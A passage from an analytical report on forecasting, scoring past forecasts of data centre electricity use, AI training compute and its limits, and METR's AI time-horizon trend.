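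Mills defended the method before Congress in February 2000, comparing it to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the number of hot dogs and soft drinks. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, replied that such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. The 1999 corrections also included some guesses, but by 2000 the Berkeley team had made a fuller count. They estimated that making and running all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, compared with Mills's estimate of 13%.

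National statistics were also evidence against Mills's estimate. Electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year over the next four years, while internet use soared. If most of the 8% load he claimed had appeared in those four years, it would have accounted for nearly all the growth in sales, leaving almost none for the rest of a booming economy.

The 8% figure spread anyway. According to Bryce, George W. Bush quoted it in a campaign speech, and investment banks and gas companies used it in their reports. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. The 2% excludes PCs, but total demand had almost stopped growing by then, so digital equipment could not have been coming to dominate electricity use.

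### The flat decade

The next major forecast started from a much better count of equipment. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007), requested by Congress, estimated how many servers, disk drives and network ports were in use. It multiplied each number by the electricity per device and added an allowance for cooling and power equipment. The total for 2006 was 61 TWh, more than double the 2000 figure. The report forecast that use would nearly double again, to over 100 TWh by 2011, if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, but would fall below its 2006 level if operators widely adopted the best existing practices.

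The *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi 2025) describes electricity use by American data centres as nearly flat from 2008 to 2014, and later Berkeley estimates put it at about 60 TWh in 2014–2016. The main projection had therefore extended a doubling that was about to end, although the 2007 study had correctly identified the waste that operators could remove.

In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* that data centres worldwide had used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Koomey, one of the co-authors, wrote in a summary of the paper, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), that computing output had risen to 6.5 times its 2010 level over the same period.

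Much of the saving came from virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several. Suppose ten servers each run one program at 10% of capacity and draw 150 watts, mostly to stay switched on. Together they draw 1,500 watts. If two servers run all ten programs at half capacity and draw 200 watts each, the total falls to 400 watts. Between 2010 and 2018 the number of servers needed per task fell by a factor of five, so 6.5 times as much computing required only 30% more servers.

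Operators also cut the electricity used for cooling and other overheads. This is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computers. In 2007 values of 2 to 3 were common, but companies were moving their work to very large data centres with much lower values. Average PUE fell by 25% from 2010 to 2018, roughly enough to offset the 30% increase in servers (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.98). But the electricity used by storage drives more than doubled, because capacity grew 26-fold while electricity per terabyte fell almost tenfold.

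Electricity use stayed flat only because two fast trends happened to cancel out. Computing output grew by about 26% a year, while the electricity needed per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. If it had fallen by only 10% a year, total use would have nearly tripled in eight years. Some of the savings also could not be repeated indefinitely. PUE cannot fall below 1, so an operator who has already cut it from 2.5 to 1.25 can save at most another 20% that way.

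### Why the lesson stopped working

Berkeley's 2016 report projected the electricity use of American data centres to 2020, but by 2018 their use was higher than in any of the report's scenarios. The report had missed the growth of AI servers, according to Data Center Dynamics. Use rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Data Center Electricity Demand Projected to Double or Triple by 2028*. The upturn began in 2017, about three years before *Science* published the article on flat global demand, which used data only up to 2018.

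The IEA rightly rejected headlines claiming that data could consume a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025; data centres used about 1.5% in 2024. But it also expected data centre demand to stay flat until 2021, which was wrong. Its later figures show that demand grew by 12% a year from 2019 to 2024.

These forecasts were wrong for different reasons. Mills greatly overestimated how much electricity computers were already using, and the 2007 projection underestimated how much waste operators would remove, so both forecasts were too high. The 2016 report's forecast was too low because it missed a new use for computers. Someone who looked only at the direction of the first two errors would have concluded that forecasters always exaggerate demand. Corrections for past bias also failed for most quantities in the American energy outlooks.

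IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer. Shehabi says that developers currently use more efficient chips to build larger models, whereas earlier savings came from removing waste.

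Mills argues in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025) that efficiency is the reason demand has risen, because cheaper computing leads people to use far more of it. This describes recent years fairly well, but not 2010 to 2018, when computing also became much cheaper and data centres used hardly any more electricity.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In December 2024 Berkeley Lab forecast that American data centres would use 325–580 TWh in 2028 (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The newest edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts their use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier range for that year. Its forecast for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) and its 2026 update cover the whole world.

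| Forecast | Area | Starting estimate (TWh) | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IEA, 2025 | World | 415 in 2024 | 945 |
| IEA, 2026 | World | 485 in 2025 | 950 |
| Berkeley, 2026 | United States | 192 in 2024 | 649, with a range of 521–843 |

The electricity used by data centres worldwide grew by 17% in 2025, as the agency had projected. The agency now forecasts growth of about 14% a year until 2030. Investment is booming, but shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections make much faster growth less likely in the next few years. These shortages may also limit AI training. The agency's 2025 scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if AI spreads slowly, to more than 1,700 TWh.

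Smith and colleagues obtained the Berkeley range by setting all the uncertain inputs to their low or high values at once. The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States in 2030, about 430 TWh, is still below the bottom of that range, even though the two teams use similar methods. An updated forecast by EPRI, an electricity research institute, runs from roughly 390 to 800 TWh. The Berkeley range covers uncertainty about chip shipments and how hard the servers work, but not a technical breakthrough, a change in the market or a shortage of grid power, so it is too narrow to serve as a prediction interval.

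Even the number of chips is hard to forecast. Since the 2024 report, market analysts have cut some of their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. But they raised their revenue forecasts during 2025, because customers are buying fewer but more powerful chips. Halving the electricity forecast to match the number of chips would therefore have been a large error.

Shehabi says forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and data centres under construction, but longer ones are "anyone's guess". Berkeley's range for 2028 will be the first that can be checked against actual electricity use.

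### What is measured and what is announced

Utilities meter the total electricity they sell, so that figure is fairly reliable. American electricity demand rose by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. But a hot summer and a cold winter contributed, so the increases don't measure how much data centres added.

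Figures for data centres alone are mostly estimates based on equipment shipments and assumptions about how much power each device draws. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives a range of 196 to 400 TWh for the world in 2020. Those two figures came from the only research groups whose global models were judged credible in a review of 258 estimates. A forecast that starts from the wrong figure could be off by a factor of two before any growth is added.

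Requests for grid connections are much weaker evidence, because a request is only a plan. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many are real* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the American total at more than 700 gigawatts (GW). In Britain, requests for 140 proposed data centres could total 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

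A developer can ask several utilities for a connection and build only where one first becomes available. Developers also request more power than they expect to use, to allow for maintenance and backup, and data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average. Suppose a company plans one data centre that will draw 100 megawatts on average, and requests 200 megawatts in each of three states. Its requests add up to six times the power it will use.

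Smith and colleagues calculate that, under their main forecast for 2030, data centres would need 148 GW of connections. Connection requests in Texas alone total more than three times that. If developers built everything in the American connection queue and used half the capacity, data centres would consume about 3,070 TWh a year, three-quarters of all the electricity the country used in 2024.

Speculative requests may also distort forecasts of total demand if utilities count them as future customers. Berkeley's estimate that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 relies on a forecast by the organisation that oversees grid reliability. That forecast implies that all other uses will grow by 24% in six years. The IEA expects total American demand to grow by only a little over 420 TWh in five years. At a steady growth rate, data centres in Berkeley's main forecast would add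 about 410 TWh over the same period, leaving almost no growth for other uses, so these forecasts can't all be right.

Utilities generally earn more when they build more, so they have mixed incentives to remove doubtful projects from their plans. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this is complicating attempts to weed out speculation. Some states have still begun charging for requests. Charges could sharply shrink the queue of requests even while data centres use more electricity each year, so a shorter queue would not by itself be evidence of weaker demand.

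## Forecasts of AI computing power and of the limits on it

The shortages that hold back data centres may also hold back training compute. Many AI timelines depend on a forecast of training compute, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The forecaster estimates how much compute some ability requires, then estimates when a developer will be able to use that much compute in one training run. Researchers have published growth trends for training compute since at least 2018, so we can compare the early trends with the compute developers later used.

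### Scoring the compute trends

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. OpenAI didn't predict how long the trend would last, but said it was worth preparing for the consequences if it continued.

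The table extends this trend and three others to September 2026 and uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the outcome. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put Astra's training compute at nearly 10^27 FLOP, about twice that of the previous largest known run, xAI's Grok 4.

| Trend | Compute in September 2026 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: doubling every 3.4 months | 4 × 10^32 | 400,000 times too high |
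| Doubling every two years from the same start | 3 × 10^24 | 300 times too low |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 10^27 | About right |
| Epoch AI, 2024: growth of four- to fivefold a year | 2–4 × 10^27 | 2–4 times too high |

Part of OpenAI's error may lie in its last data point, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, now lists that model at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of what OpenAI's figures imply. In Epoch's data, no model reached 300,000 times AlexNet's compute until GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. But compute did grow quickly at first, rising 14,000-fold from AlexNet to Google's translation system of September 2016, or about elevenfold a year.

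Growth then slowed. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly using spare capacity. Experiments beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. If so, the early growth was a one-off gain, like the savings from idle servers that kept data centres' electricity use flat.

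A forecaster in 2018 could have seen that the trend would not last by working out its cost. If chips deliver 35% more computing per dollar each year, compute can grow 11.5-fold a year only if spending grows 8.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to about $45 billion in five years. Some people did foresee this, and the early commentary *On AI and Compute* accepted that the trend would "soon stop".

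In 2024, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasting training compute. It reported that this rate, starting from GPT-3, gives roughly the right compute for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but it had estimated the rate from data that included those models. The data available before GPT-3 gives yearly growth of 3.2-fold for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates would have predicted between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. That range contains the estimated 2.1 × 10^25, but its top is nearly nine times its bottom.

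The 2024 baseline also did well on its first real test. Extrapolated from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gives 4.5–6.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. In the 14 months since then, the largest known run has only doubled. One slow year doesn't establish a new trend, and a larger run may have gone unnoticed because developers publish less about their models than they used to.

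The measured growth rate also depends on the starting model. OpenAI's GPT models went from 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 in 2026, growing about ninefold a year. From GPT-3, the largest model of its time, to GPT-6 Astra, growth was only 3.6-fold a year. GPT-1 was far smaller than the largest models of 2018, so the faster rate includes several years of catching up that OpenAI can't repeat.

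### An old forecast that held up and a recent one that probably won't

Cotra's 2020 timeline model assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on one training run by 2025, that this budget would then double every two years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Starting from roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, these assumptions give a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The actual figures that year were 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

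Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers seem to have spent less and got more computing per dollar than Cotra assumed. These two errors probably cancelled out, as two errors did in the 1963 forecast of American energy use in 1980.

*AI 2027* forecast a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by early 2027, about 20 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. That deadline is still a few months away, but there is hardly enough hardware to meet it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the whole site trained a single model for nine months at 30% of its top speed, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer could exceed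 that by linking several sites or using less precise arithmetic, but would have had to start by mid-2026.

If compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, it will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028. Despite its twentyfold error, the scenario would then be only about a year and a half early.

Other compute forecasts are becoming hard to score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch's list of such models had three entries by September 2025. But the list includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so secrecy lowers the count even if developers train as many large models as projected.

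A forecast by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, has a similar problem. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. GPT-6 Astra came close to that figure in 2026, but the published estimate of its training compute may include later stages, so it doesn't show whether he was wrong.

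### How growth rates change an AI timeline

The time until compute reaches a required level is:

years = ln(required/current)/ln(yearly factor)

The number of years needed to reach a required level of compute grows with the logarithm of that level, as in the formula for Hubbert's peak date. The table gives this number for several levels, measured as multiples of today's compute.

| Yearly growth | 1,000 times today | 10,000 times today | 100,000 times today |
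|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fivefold | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Threefold | 6.3 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Twofold | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 | 22.7 | 28.4 |

If AI computing power grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in estimating how much is required changes the forecast date by only 1.4 years. If growth slows to threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 8.4 years instead of 5.7. At fivefold growth, the requirement would have to be about 70 times larger to cause the same delay.

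However, estimates of the computation required can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Cotra's starting points ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, for the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, to about 10^41, for the computation in all the brains that evolution produced on the way to humans. Computing power would take about 24 years to grow by that much if it increased fivefold a year, and about 56 years if it doubled each year. A forecaster can therefore neglect the requirement only if the plausible range is fairly narrow and growth stays fast.

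Growth in AI computing power has several parts, including higher spending and better chips. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives annual growth of 5.2-fold, close to the measured rate of fivefold. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improved, as in the table's last row. Forecasting a limit therefore mostly means forecasting when one of these parts will slow down.

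### Running out of text

The best-known forecast of a limit concerns the supply of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) estimated that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

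The supply of usable training text grew without people suddenly writing more. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as selected books and articles, and that a model could learn from the same text several times with little loss. Better processing in mining similarly turns resources into reserves, the deposits that can be extracted profitably.

Text also differs from oil because training a model on a page doesn't destroy the page. Text "runs out" when a single training set contains all the useful text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the revised estimate of the stock. By a common rule, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, text grows 2.2-fold. A twentyfold increase then takes 3.7 years, so training sets would reach the limit at the start of 2028.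 With a stock of 100 trillion tokens, the date would be in 2026, and with 1,000 trillion it would be in 2029.

Developers can also replace human text with other training material. They can use existing models to write synthetic data, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to check the answers, but little new human writing. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and is harder to apply to legal advice or company strategy.

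Transformer reports that for a time this kind of training improved models about as much as larger pretraining runs did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That is one reason GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But spending on it grew so fast that researchers at Epoch AI doubted the growth could continue for much more than a year. So developers can get around a shortage of text, but they need more compute to do it.

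The amount of human text is nearly fixed, but the supply of useful training material can grow. The date when developers are expected to run out of human text is therefore a reasonable forecast of when they will have to change their methods, but a poor forecast of when AI progress will stop.

### How long a training run can usefully last

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that this accounts for about a third of the growth in compute. A run can become too long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and training methods.

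Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run that starts *L* years before that date has *L* years of computing time, but its chips and methods are only e^(−*gL*) times as good as those available at the end. The product, *L* × e^(−*gL*), is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold and chips improve 1.35-fold. So *g* is ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40, and the best length for a run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

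At the current rate of growth, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 7.2 years instead of 5.7.

Unlike a mineral reserve, this limit on the length of a training run shrinks when technology improves faster. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best run would last less than six months. But each month of computing would also achieve more, so a shorter run would not mean a worse model. Developers can make up for the lost time by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

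### Power and construction

The power needed for a given amount of training compute has roughly halved each year, so fivefold annual growth in compute has needed only about 2.5-fold annual growth in power. *Data on AI Models* attributes this decline to a 12-fold gain in chip efficiency over ten years, an eightfold gain from less precise arithmetic and a fourfold gain from longer runs, which spread the same computation over more time.

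Two of the three gains have limits, because runs will probably stop getting longer and developers can't keep halving the number of bits used to store each number. If only chips kept improving, by about 28% a year, fivefold annual growth in compute would need 3.9-fold annual growth in power. If a training run draws 1 gigawatt (GW) today, its successor in three years would then draw about 59 GW, compared with 16 GW at the old rate.

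Epoch AI checked how much power its projection of the number of large models would require. The first version implied unreasonably high demand in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered the investment it had assumed.

Power is a flow, and companies can buy more of it if they pay and wait. Many have stopped waiting for grid connections. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas-fired capacity dedicated to data centres. Many of those plants may never open, for the same reasons that most grid requests overstate demand, but the plans show that a shortage of grid connections limits AI less than it seems to.

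Money can't remove the wait entirely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each step in expanding a developer's computing capacity takes.

| Step | Investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
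| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One estimate is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so longer waits delay the later steps too. Simply extrapolating OpenAI's growth put a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, and accounting for the longer waits moved that forecast to about 2035.

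Early evidence suggests that this forecast was too pessimistic. It projected that growth in OpenAI's spending on compute would slow from 2.2-fold a year. Instead, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Expected construction dates have also moved earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 it expected the site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. The estimates of waiting times for the largest projects rested on very few examples, and companies had strong reasons to build faster than estimated.

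In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This shorter-range forecast will soon be easy to score. Satellite images and building permits make such forecasts much more reliable than extrapolated curves, but only for the roughly two years that construction takes.

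### Chips and the labs' share of them

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. As with solar capacity, the total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if sales keep growing at this pace, the total's growth will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

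Supply can still increase suddenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in one quarter. Scarcity is also raising prices. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in spring 2026 than at the start of the year. Higher prices encourage chipmakers to expand, as they do mining companies, but a new factory takes four or five years.

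Leading AI developers have increased their compute faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Their share can't exceed 100%, so their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total indefinitely.

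A developer can postpone the effect on its largest model by using a larger share of its own computers for training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold annually for another year or two. That share can't exceed 100% either, so trends in the largest training runs combine growth in the number of chips, which factories can sustain, with two rising shares, which must level off.

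### Money

Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. If total investment grew at that rate while the world economy stayed the same size, it would exceed all economic output in less than nine years. Once the leading developers can no longer gain compute by taking over other people's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

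Finance is the hardest limit to forecast because the supply of capital depends on AI's results. Good results attract more capital. Anthropic's revenue rose from a yearly rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it pay for more computing. But disappointing results can make capital disappear much faster than an oil field declines.

Anthropic's plans already imply slower growth. Parekh reports that its data centre capacity is due to rise from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. That is 3.6-fold growth, then 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold. If each gigawatt provides about a third more computing every year, as OpenAI's recently did, Anthropic's compute would grow about 2.5-fold in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2028. The company has signed leases worth some $530 billion, which are stronger evidence that the capacity will be built than a request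 for a grid connection, although American utilities also cancelled reactors after signing orders for them.

In autumn 2026 investors became less confident that the boom would continue. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

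A share price reflects investors' forecasts, and investors can all be wrong at once, so the fall is weak evidence about how useful AI will be. It matters more because it could slow growth, since lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Any effect on training compute would be delayed, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the computing capacity due to open in 2027 was already under construction when prices fell, so a cut in funding at the end of 2026 would mainly reduce what developers can use from 2028 onwards.

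A plateau in spending would be enough to lengthen an AI timeline. If spending stayed at the 2026 level, companies would still add chips, and total computing capacity would keep rising for years. But once developers' shares of that capacity and the length of training runs had also levelled off, the largest run would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years instead of six.

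## Extending the trend in AI capability

Training compute is only an input, so forecasters still have to turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of capability. Many skip that step and extend METR's trend in time horizons instead. METR put the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025 and at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Between those dates, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth was already slowing. METR publishes its data, so we can check both claims.

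### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

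Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* grows, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. If *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

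METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of *h* for the best models against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The calculation of *h* doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to fall on a line.

### From seven months to 3.6

| Published | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
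| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already raised the possibility of faster growth. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reported that four leading models released later in 2025 were one to three months ahead of the seven-month doubling trend.

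Part of the change came from the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models. ErnestScribbler found that varying the human times barely changes the doubling time, but did not vary the tasks, so the growth rate is less certain than that test suggests.

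Later measurements allow a rough check of the January rates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth from there gives 19 hours at the slowest January rate, 37 at the middle one and 93 at the fastest. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but on new tasks. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about 5 hours in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks. If the same ratio held in November, 27 hours on the new tasks would be nearly 70 on the old ones. On either set of tasks, the slowest rate was too low and the fastest too high, but whether the middle rate was too high or too low depends on the conversion between them.

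### An S-curve through 15 models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 leading models that METR had measured from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. They fitted an S-curve:

*h* = *γ*/(1 + e^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)))

Here *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and the two *δ* values set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already been slowing for months. METR had also considered an S-curve, but reported that its inflection point lay far in the future.

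Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts". They also criticized METR's first paper, fairly, for dismissing the S-curve without showing the fit.

Growth may have slowed in 2025. Between April and November, the best horizon in the sample rose from 94 minutes to 173, a doubling time of about eight months. Growth had been much faster the previous year. But the interval around the November figure ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the apparent slowdown could easily have been noise.

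### Minutes or logarithms

The two sides disagree mostly because they measured errors differently. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve misses the oldest model by a factor of 30 and a recent one by less than half, the first miss counts more under METR's measure, but the second can count more under Ge and colleagues' because recent horizons are much longer.

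| Model | Measured horizon | Value on the curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 138 minutes | 200 minutes | 3,844 | 0.14 |

Measured in minutes, the error on GPT-5 counts about 4,000 times as much as the error on GPT-2, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly tests whether the curve describes the earlier years. The GPT-2 error counts about 80 times as much as the GPT-5 error if both are measured in logarithms.

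We can approximately reconstruct the curve from its published inflection date. With a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early growth rate of 0.8% a day, it comes within about ten minutes of the measured horizon of every 2025 model in the sample. It also gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with a measured value of two seconds. That is a 16,000-fold error, but the difference is only about two seconds, which is too small to affect the fit when errors are measured in minutes.

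METR's uncertainty about each model's time horizon is closer to a constant percentage than to a constant number of minutes. Its intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction both for GPT-4, at 5 minutes, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. Minimizing squared errors in minutes therefore gives the most influence to the models whose horizons are least certain in minutes. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better, and also suits a question about exponential growth. But it gives a lot of weight to GPT-2, which may be a poor guide to how AI improves now.

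On the error measure that Ge and colleagues used, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because METR had not tried to minimise that error. They also acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

### What the next models did to the curve

Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the sample. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for it, well above the fitted ceiling. But the interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, too wide for this result alone to rule out the curve.

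The single S-curve failed within months. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The newer task set had raised some models' horizons, so a fair comparison should raise the curve's ceiling too. Raising it by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, gives 5.4 hours, near the bottom of the interval. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

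Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model with two parts. They suggested that base models had improved along one S-curve and that training models to reason step by step, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had added a second:

*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The model multiplies a base part by a reasoning part, so a new technique can keep the total rising while an older one levels off. A product of simple S-curves spaced out in time provably grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point. When the model was fitted to METR's data, the base part had its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

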